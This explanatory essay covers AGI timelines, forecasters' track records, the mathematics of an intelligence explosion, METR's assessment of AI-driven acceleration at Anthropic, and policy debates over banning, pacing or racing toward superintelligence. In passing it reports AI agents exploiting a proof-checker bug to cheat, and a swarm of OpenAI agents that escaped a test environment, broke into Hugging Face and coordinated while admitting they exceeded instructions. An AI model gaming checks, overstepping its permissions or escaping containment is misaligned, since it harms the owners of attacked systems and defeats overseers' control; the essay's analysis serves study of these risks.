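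The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The central dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site. Eleven months later, the group expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

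That swing supports the philosopher Toby Ord's case for broad timelines, which means taking a wide range of dates seriously instead of planning around one. He asks when AI could bring civilizational change, for example by becoming able to take over the world, making half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubling the speed of technological progress. One critic objected that these events are vague and might happen at very different times. Ord agreed, but saw no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If the milestone were replacing 99% of today's remote jobs, forecasters would have to work out how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and people might keep some of those jobs only because the law requires a person to be responsible.

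### How accurate have forecasters been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they say "six months", readers should expect six to eighteen months.

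Todd himself predicted faster progress than most, but his forecasts were still too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by that September. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

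Other forecasters did well or erred in the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills and somewhat too low on computer use. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

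None of these people has a record of predicting AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from, that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because AI systems score too well on them, and that nobody independently checks the most influential models of AI progress. They find it somewhat reassuring that surveys, prediction sites and compute-based calculations have all moved toward earlier dates. These methods aren't fully independent, though, since the people behind them see the same new AI systems and charts. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions.

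One prediction in Todd's comparison that most forecasters got right was that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Their record therefore gives a reason to move dates earlier for definitions based on what AI can do in tests, especially in mathematics and programming. It gives much less reason to do so for explosive growth or other definitions based on AI's effects.

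## What would follow AGI, and how fast?

Even with the exact date of AGI, predicting its effects would require knowing how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence and how long new abilities take to change people's lives. One period could be short and the other long. Superintelligence might arrive a year after AGI, but clinical trials, factory construction and building permits could then delay its effects for decades. Or AI might stay near the human level for thirty years and steadily take over office work throughout.

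### From Good's argument to a number

Irving John Good made the classic argument for a short first interval. He argued that a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The argument is a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to speed up. The easy improvements come first. The tenth machine in the series might be far cleverer than the first and still need ten years to find the next advance, because only very hard problems are left. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

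Economists describe this race with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Each time the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles, software quality doubles r times. Quality is roughly how much AI work a company can get out of a fixed set of chips. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers, since the same chips can run twice as many each time quality doubles.

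To double software quality once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but a workforce twice as large supplies it:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.25, this comes to 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, it comes to 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI software becomes three to six times as efficient each year, which means its efficiency doubles every five to eight months. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

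| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 1.25, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just under four years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and nothing in nature sustains it. Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to make growth level off long before then, but nobody knows how good the software would be by that point.

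### Is r above 1?

Most published estimates of r are above 1. *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 for software in several fields, including computer vision and computer chess. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

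That is near the fast end of what the simple formula allows. Starting from a six-month doubling, the pace takes 19 months to grow tenfold if r is 1.9, but three and a half years if r is 1.25. The first doubling could take less than six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

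The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If doubling the workforce multiplies its output by only 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is less than 1, the ratio between one doubling time and the last becomes:

2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

*GATE* at one point takes λ to be 0.4, so doubling the research input raises output by 32%. With r still at 1.25, each doubling then takes 95% as long as the last. The threshold for an explosion is still r = 1, but this explosion would be slow, with the pace taking about eight years to grow tenfold.

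The estimates are also doubtful because they come from years when people did the research and the chips available for experiments kept getting better and more plentiful. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the chips, which would not multiply in the same way during an explosion driven by software alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judged the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software "not conclusive", but strong enough that people should prepare for it.

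### Four routes to superintelligence

An r below 1 would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but not superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from one to the other, and AI developers could follow all four at once. (For them, a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of human experts.)

The most predictable route is to keep scaling up. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together these multiply the effective supply of computing power roughly tenfold a year, or ten billion times in a decade. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall to about a quarter each year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. It is much less clear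 how much this computing power would improve AI's abilities. Brute force alone fails even at chess, where the best programs win by ruling out unpromising moves.

Researchers might also find a better way to build AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish additions to today's approach, such as lasting memory, from a paradigm shift, such as a new way of training or different hardware. They think even AGI will require some of these additions. A paradigm shift is nearly impossible to forecast, and developers are most likely to look for one if the current approach stops improving.

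On the third route, many AGIs together form what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. It might be a company with no human staff. Its chief executive could talk separately with every employee at once, so the company would need fewer layers of managers. Such groups might also form without anyone planning them, as AI agents buy services from each other.

The last route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three kinds by analogy with human evolution. AI can improve the code and chips that produce the next AI, much as a species' genes change. It can also produce knowledge for its successors to learn from, as people do with textbooks. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, by training on games it played against itself. Finally, AI systems can specialize, much as Einstein could work out general relativity because other people grew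 his food. Specializing saves resources, which the group can use to support more specialists.

### What could slow AI down after AGI?

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This would be a less serious obstacle if AIs did the research. Training 18 times as many people takes years, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by moving chips from other work.

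Those researchers would still need to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More AI researchers would then be sharing the same chips, while each experiment needed more chips. If small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale, this obstacle mostly disappears. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far this goes. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and a million AI researchers who need the result would all have to wait for it.

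Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can practice on problems they make up, because a computer can check the answers. A model learning to run a shop has no such check, and before it can practice on simulated customers, somebody has to find out how real customers behave.

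A related worry is that AI improves only at what its developers can measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Several other agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that rewarded the agents' scores would have made them better at cheating.

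The most fundamental doubt is whether AI trained on human writing can form truly new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If they are right, AI may need to discover concepts by observing and experimenting on the physical world, where thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes. Even so, a large group of AI systems might outperform any human organization by using existing concepts faster.

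Companies might also run out of money, electricity or chips, or today's neural networks might turn out to be a dead end. Governments could slow AI down on purpose, perhaps after a serious accident. Each obstacle has a plausible way around it, and Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each obstacle as an open question. This uncertainty is a good reason to reject confident predictions either way about whether there will be a one-year explosion.

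### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether such a loop has begun comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR worked there for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment.

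The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

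The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

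METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't examine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to trust that judgment.

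Even if the pace has doubled, that is not yet an explosion, in which the pace would keep rising because each model was better at research than the last. A company that gives all its researchers a good assistant will speed up once and may then continue at the new pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. It also found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, with some signs that AI would soon do more by itself.

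Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this threshold in July, though METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that AI was not yet contributing enough to research to set off an explosion but was probably getting close.

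### The case that AI is a normal technology

Even if superintelligence arrives quickly, people's lives might change slowly, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They also deny that AGI is a milestone.

The builders of the first atomic bomb knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and within weeks it had helped to end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither as obvious nor as immediate in its effect, though many people expect it to be both. In their view, no particular level of ability marks the point where AI becomes AGI, and a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently the next day.

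They attribute the lack of immediate effects to slow diffusion. A hospital can't use a new model until somebody has built a suitable product, trained the staff, reorganized the work and settled who is liable for mistakes. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year, but it transformed society because it went on for decades. Workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines still do badly.

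Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. The theorem-prover from earlier might learn to manage a shop's stock perfectly and still have no power over the shop if the owner doesn't give it access to the bank account. People decide how much access to grant, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI will become uncontrollable once its capability passes some critical point.

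They argue that tests alone can't show whether a new system will transform the economy, because its effects depend so much on its surroundings, and that people will be able to identify the important model only in hindsight. Events have partly supported this. When OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, experts disagreed about whether he was right, and most people continued working as usual.

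Their argument about diffusion is strongest for hospitals and weakest for AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. If the length of the first interval depends mainly on AI research, slow adoption elsewhere will do little to lengthen it. Slow adoption could even make the change more abrupt, because AI might improve enormously inside a few companies before most firms have adopted the previous version.

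Adoption elsewhere is also faster than it was for electricity. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is less than 0.1% of world output. At an eightfold annual rate, their revenue would pass 5% of world output in about two years, which would be unlike any earlier technology. At the 2024 rate, that would take nearly twice as long. Firms can also spend a lot on AI before they learn to use it well, so revenue may overstate how much they benefit from it.

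When Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, they assume that people have to adapt to the technology. Factories had to replace their steam engines and rearrange their machines before electric motors paid off. An AI that could do everything a remote worker can might instead adapt to the firm, as a new employee does when given an email account and a week to learn the routine. Today's AI doesn't learn jobs that way, so for now the comparison mostly holds.

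Slow diffusion is also less reassuring about harm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and inject each person.

### How a small remainder holds everything back

Both intervals depend on how much the slowest part of a job delays the rest. Suppose a task takes ten hours and AI does nine hours of it instantly. The task still takes an hour, so it goes ten times faster, and making the AI even better at its part can't improve on that. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster:

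overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI takes over the part of the work that used to take 90% of the time, doing that part 10 times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster. Doing it 100 times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster, and the overall speedup can't exceed 10 times however fast AI gets.

Anthropic may be an example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using its best internal model felt about twelve times as productive on average, but the company's models were improving only twice as fast. The formula gives this result if AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, so the gap may also be due to staff exaggerating.

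The formula is too pessimistic if people can use more of what has become easy to produce to make up for what is still scarce. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code per person. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives a rise in research output of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, output could at most double. Extra code can partly replace careful thought, as when a researcher tries five versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and one reply to the note described programmers who now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

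People who expect fast change have a better answer, which is that the last 10% doesn't stay at 10%. If the next model can do nine-tenths of what remained, only 1% of the work is left and the limit rises from 10 to 100. What matters is how quickly the human part shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works this out for AI research and finds that an explosion requires two conditions:

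r × η > 1

r × μ ÷ (1 − σ) > 1

Here η (eta) is how fast effective computing power grows as the technology improves, μ (mu) is how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and σ (sigma) is how easily one research task can stand in for another. The first condition resembles the earlier one, r > 1, but the second is new. If r is 1.25 and σ is 0.5, then μ must exceed 0.4, which means that each doubling of the technology must remove at least 24% of the remaining human-only tasks. AI that kept getting cheaper without learning to choose good experiments would fail this second condition.

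Outside AI research, the part of the work done by people may not shrink so easily. The law requires judges to be people, and only legislators can change that, however much AI improves. New tasks also appear as old ones take less effort. Both points support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they apply much more to courts and hospitals than to a company trying to automate itself.

### What the two sides agreed on

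In July 2025 Kapoor attended a workshop with Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

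Their agreement depends on what they mean by "strong AGI", which is something like "humans in the cloud": AI that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work by itself and coordinate with others at least as well as the best humans. It can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They think automating one part of AI research will leave another as the bottleneck, and workers whose tasks disappear will usually move to different ones. The *AI 2027* group adds that this might stop being true shortly before strong AGI arrives.

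They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor are conceding less than it seems. A system that learns a new job as fast as the best human has already overcome much of what makes AI slow to adopt, so the definition of strong AGI assumes away most of their argument. They think companies can't build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from experience in the real world, which takes time. They expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next fifty years.

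The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will come soon, and much less about what would follow it. Under a weaker definition, such as matching the median adult at most cognitive tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AGI might arrive soon and still deny that much would follow. People can debate what happens after AGI without noticing that one side means humans in the cloud and the other means a good chatbot.

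All five expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks soon, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra nearly reached an expert score on that test within a year, at least with OpenAI's own software. They also agreed that AI might still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, because real websites produce an endless variety of rare errors. They did not expect AI to be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. Both sides were wrong about this, at least in mathematics, where AI proved famous conjectures in 2026.

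They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group agreed only narrowly. Its members' median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, the group's median for a similar milestone, AI that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was around the end of 2027.

They remained divided on recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* group expects it to produce an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect outside obstacles that a better-designed AI can't remove, such as a lack of real-world data. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement. The statement also supports several policies, including more openness from AI companies, and warns that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

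### A thousandfold disagreement

Ajeya Cotra described the wider dispute in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025. She said many people now expect AGI but assume it will merely keep progress going, so that 2050 will differ from 2025 about as much as 2025 differed from 2000. Cotra sees a good chance that 2050 will be as different from today as today is from hunter-gatherer times. That would be 10,000 years of change in 25 years, a ratio of 400 to 1. According to the interview's summary, expert opinions differ by a factor of 1,000.

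Both sides appeal to history, but to different periods. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without making growth visibly faster. On this view, new technology keeps growth at 2%, and AI will be the next to do so. They also think that convincing stories about fast change have always left out some obstacle.

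Those who expect fast change point to economic growth over the last 10,000 years. Growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1% a year, so today's 2% is already extremely fast. They explain the acceleration by a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. But factories can turn wealth into more robots and chips, so the loop would resume if AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots. Skeptics reply that estimates of Bronze Age growth are too unreliable to support this argument.

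The long-run argument is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 2%. It doesn't show that growth will speed up once AI can do intellectual work, because Cotra's loop needs physical work too. If an AGI can only work through a computer, people still have to mine the copper and build the power stations. The argument therefore supports fast change after self-sufficient AI much better than it supports fast change after AGI.

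Part of the disagreement may also come from how economists measure growth. One reader of the interview pointed out that AI now produces vast numbers of pictures, but that these add little to GDP because each costs almost nothing. Two people could therefore expect the same physical changes and still give very different GDP forecasts.

### What evidence would favor each side?

Both sides expect AI to look fairly normal until strong AGI is close, so today's employment and growth figures are weak evidence about which side is right. Evidence should appear inside the AI companies before it appears in those figures.

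| What to watch | Favors fast change | Favors slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | It keeps rising with each new model | It rises once and then levels off |
| Who directs AI research | AI chooses the experiments and reviews the results | AI writes the code, but people still make the choices |
| Experiments | Small ones reliably predict what works at large scale | Only experiments near full size are informative |
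| Ordinary work | High test scores soon lead to reliable work without supervision | AI passes the tests but still can't be trusted to book a flight |
| Learning on the job | A model picks up a new job about as fast as a person does | Each new job needs its own data, training and software |
| The wider economy | Growth rises far above 2–3% a year | AI revenue soars, but growth hardly changes |

METR's report is relevant to the first row, but a single doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with both columns. If METR repeated the assessment in late 2027 and found progress at four or five times the old pace, without a matching rise in computing power, a single jump would no longer explain the figures. If progress were still at about twice the old pace despite much better models, that would suggest that something other than AI's skill was limiting research.

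For the second row, Cotra wants companies to report what share of their code changes AI both writes and reviews. She argues that as long as people have to approve everything, that limits how fast research can go. She also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, rather than only when they release a model, because an explosion could begin with a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

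## Which strategies depend on the definition?

Governments and AI companies have to choose strategies before most of this evidence is available. Some people want to forbid superintelligence, some want their own country to build it first, some want to slow AI down, and some want to prepare for it without trying to change its pace. Nearly all of them assume that something important happens when AI reaches a certain level, but they have different levels in mind, and a strategy that is sensible for one level can be useless or dangerous for another.

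### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement's signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and the political commentator Steve Bannon.

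The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The proposed prohibition would leave weaker systems legal, and the signatories want companies to build "controllable AI tools" for particular problems in health, energy and education instead of superintelligence.

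The signatories argue that nobody knows how to control an AI that outperforms everyone, and that the first mistake could be fatal, so developers should have to show that it is safe before they build it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a safety requirement more than a ban. The actor Stephen Fry goes further and says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. That doesn't follow from the definition, since a chess program outperforms all humans at chess and anyone can switch it off. Whether people could control an AI that was equally dominant at most other things is a question of fact, and the signatories want scientists to agree on the answer before anyone builds one.

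The word "most" in the institute's definition affects which systems would be illegal. Suppose a successor to the theorem-prover beats every human at all ninety written problems on the earlier list but fails at all ten of the month-long jobs. It would be an illegal superintelligence under the institute's definition, but legal under Bostrom's, which requires superiority in "virtually all domains".

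A ban on superintelligence would allow much more under Google DeepMind's definition, which requires an AI to outperform large groups of experts. A company could legally build an AI that beat every individual expert at everything. It could then rent more chips and run a million copies, which together might outperform a whole research field. That would break the ban, even though the company had developed nothing new.

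Enforcement lowers the threshold further. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so inspectors trying to prevent superintelligence would have to stop some training runs that would have produced something weaker. The more uncertain their forecasts, the more of these runs they would have to stop.

The second condition, public support, also depends on what people take "superintelligence" to mean. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is good evidence that Americans are cautious, though the respondents may have pictured very different machines. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who support today's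 unregulated development, but some of the remaining 95% might still want a regulated race.

### Stopping before full AGI

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, would stop earlier, before anyone builds what he calls "full" AGI, a system that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI that lacks one of the three is easier to control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent, but it does nothing else. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives, and a simple chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for instructions.

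Keep the Future Human describes a full AGI running a research hospital, reading every new medical paper, designing treatments and managing clinical trials as well as the best specialists could. The same system could run a crime syndicate that hacked and blackmailed thousands of victims at once, while the police automated much more slowly. Aguirre's alternative is "tool AI", which combines narrow systems with general ones of roughly human ability and keeps all of them under guaranteed human control. Stopping at tool AI would therefore rule out both the automated hospital and the syndicate.

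The best reason to start a ban at full AGI rather than at superintelligence is that there may be little time between them. An AI that outperforms the best AI researchers without help could design its own successor, so a ban that began only with the successor might come too late.

This reasoning depends on Aguirre's demanding definition of AGI. Under DeepMind's definition, AGI only has to match the median adult, who doesn't know how to design an AI model, so stopping there would give up many of the benefits and gain much less safety. Anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that AGI already exists would have to conclude that it is too late to stop before reaching it.

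Aguirre's three properties are a better guide than the word "AGI", but each is a matter of degree, and autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. The theorem-prover is highly intelligent but works badly alone. If its developer gave it a better way of keeping notes and access to the shop's bank account, it would become more autonomous without any new training. OpenAI's software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in much the same way. A regulator who tested only the model, without added software, could approve a system that would exceed the limit a week later, after a customer added some.

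### Slowing the frontier

The most influential proposal of 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. It doesn't mention AGI as a threshold. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because the models were still too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being told to. The agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts the world's largest collection of AI models. *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, an article on the Czech business site CzechCrunch, reports that they carried out about 17,600 operations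 there and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, where one wrote that it had gone beyond its instructions, but that it saw no other way to do the task and that the others were doing the same.

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

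- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The first step needs no definition of AGI, and neither does much of the second, for which Amodei suggests checkpoints tied to particular abilities. For example, a model that can escape from ordinary containment would have to pass a certification before the company could go further with it. Testers don't need to agree on whether a model is generally intelligent to check whether it escapes, and someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible still has good reason to care about the result.

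*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability, so somebody still has to choose the level. The paper argues that slowing US development would also slow China's, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

The destination matters most for how long the slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make a superintelligent AI pursue the goals people want. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United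 States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Two years might well be enough to stop agents like OpenAI's from hacking their way out of tests. Success there would be weak evidence that the same methods work on a system that outperforms every human who checks it. Part of the gap between Amodei's one or two years and Lifland's many years reflects disagreement about how hard the research is, but part depends on which system has to be safe.

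*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Full recursive self-improvement is also a threshold, and inspectors would find it harder to check than an escape. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Also, "full" could mean that AI chooses the experiments, or that no human is involved at all.

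Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if they couldn't. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether a pause would still be undesirable if every relevant country joined it. His answer would separate his fear that China would get ahead from his belief in the benefits of continuing development.

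### Who sets the pace, and what should slow down?

The heads of several rival companies supported Amodei in September. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also agreed that development needs to slow. Amodei wants the government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to limit their products can look like a cartel. Altman thinks they can start without an exemption.

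Other people distrust the company proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. This matters for the choice of threshold because a company in the lead would benefit from a limit just above the level of its own best model, which would stop rivals from overtaking it. Checkpoints based on specific dangers are harder to exploit in this way than a general limit on capability.

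Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends slowing the release of AI but not its development. AI companies could follow the same rule as drug companies, which may experiment freely in the laboratory but have to test a drug before pharmacies sell it. This would help against criminals who misuse a new model. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test. It also would not slow recursive self-improvement, since a company can speed up its research with a model that it never sells. AI is more like a virus in a laboratory than a drug, because it can do harm even if nobody sells it.

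Governments were less receptive than the companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### Racing to be first

On September 29, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The argument for racing is that the first country to reach some level of AI will gain a lead nobody else can close. That claim is much more plausible for some levels than for others.

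Suppose two countries improve their AI along the same path, one six months behind the other. If software quality doubles every six months, the leader's software is always twice as good as the follower's, and the follower stays close indefinitely. But if each doubling takes 28% less time than the last, as the highest published estimate of the returns to research implies, and the first takes six months, the leader's software will be twice as good as the follower's after six months and about thirty times as good after twenty months. A lead of a few months might then be decisive.

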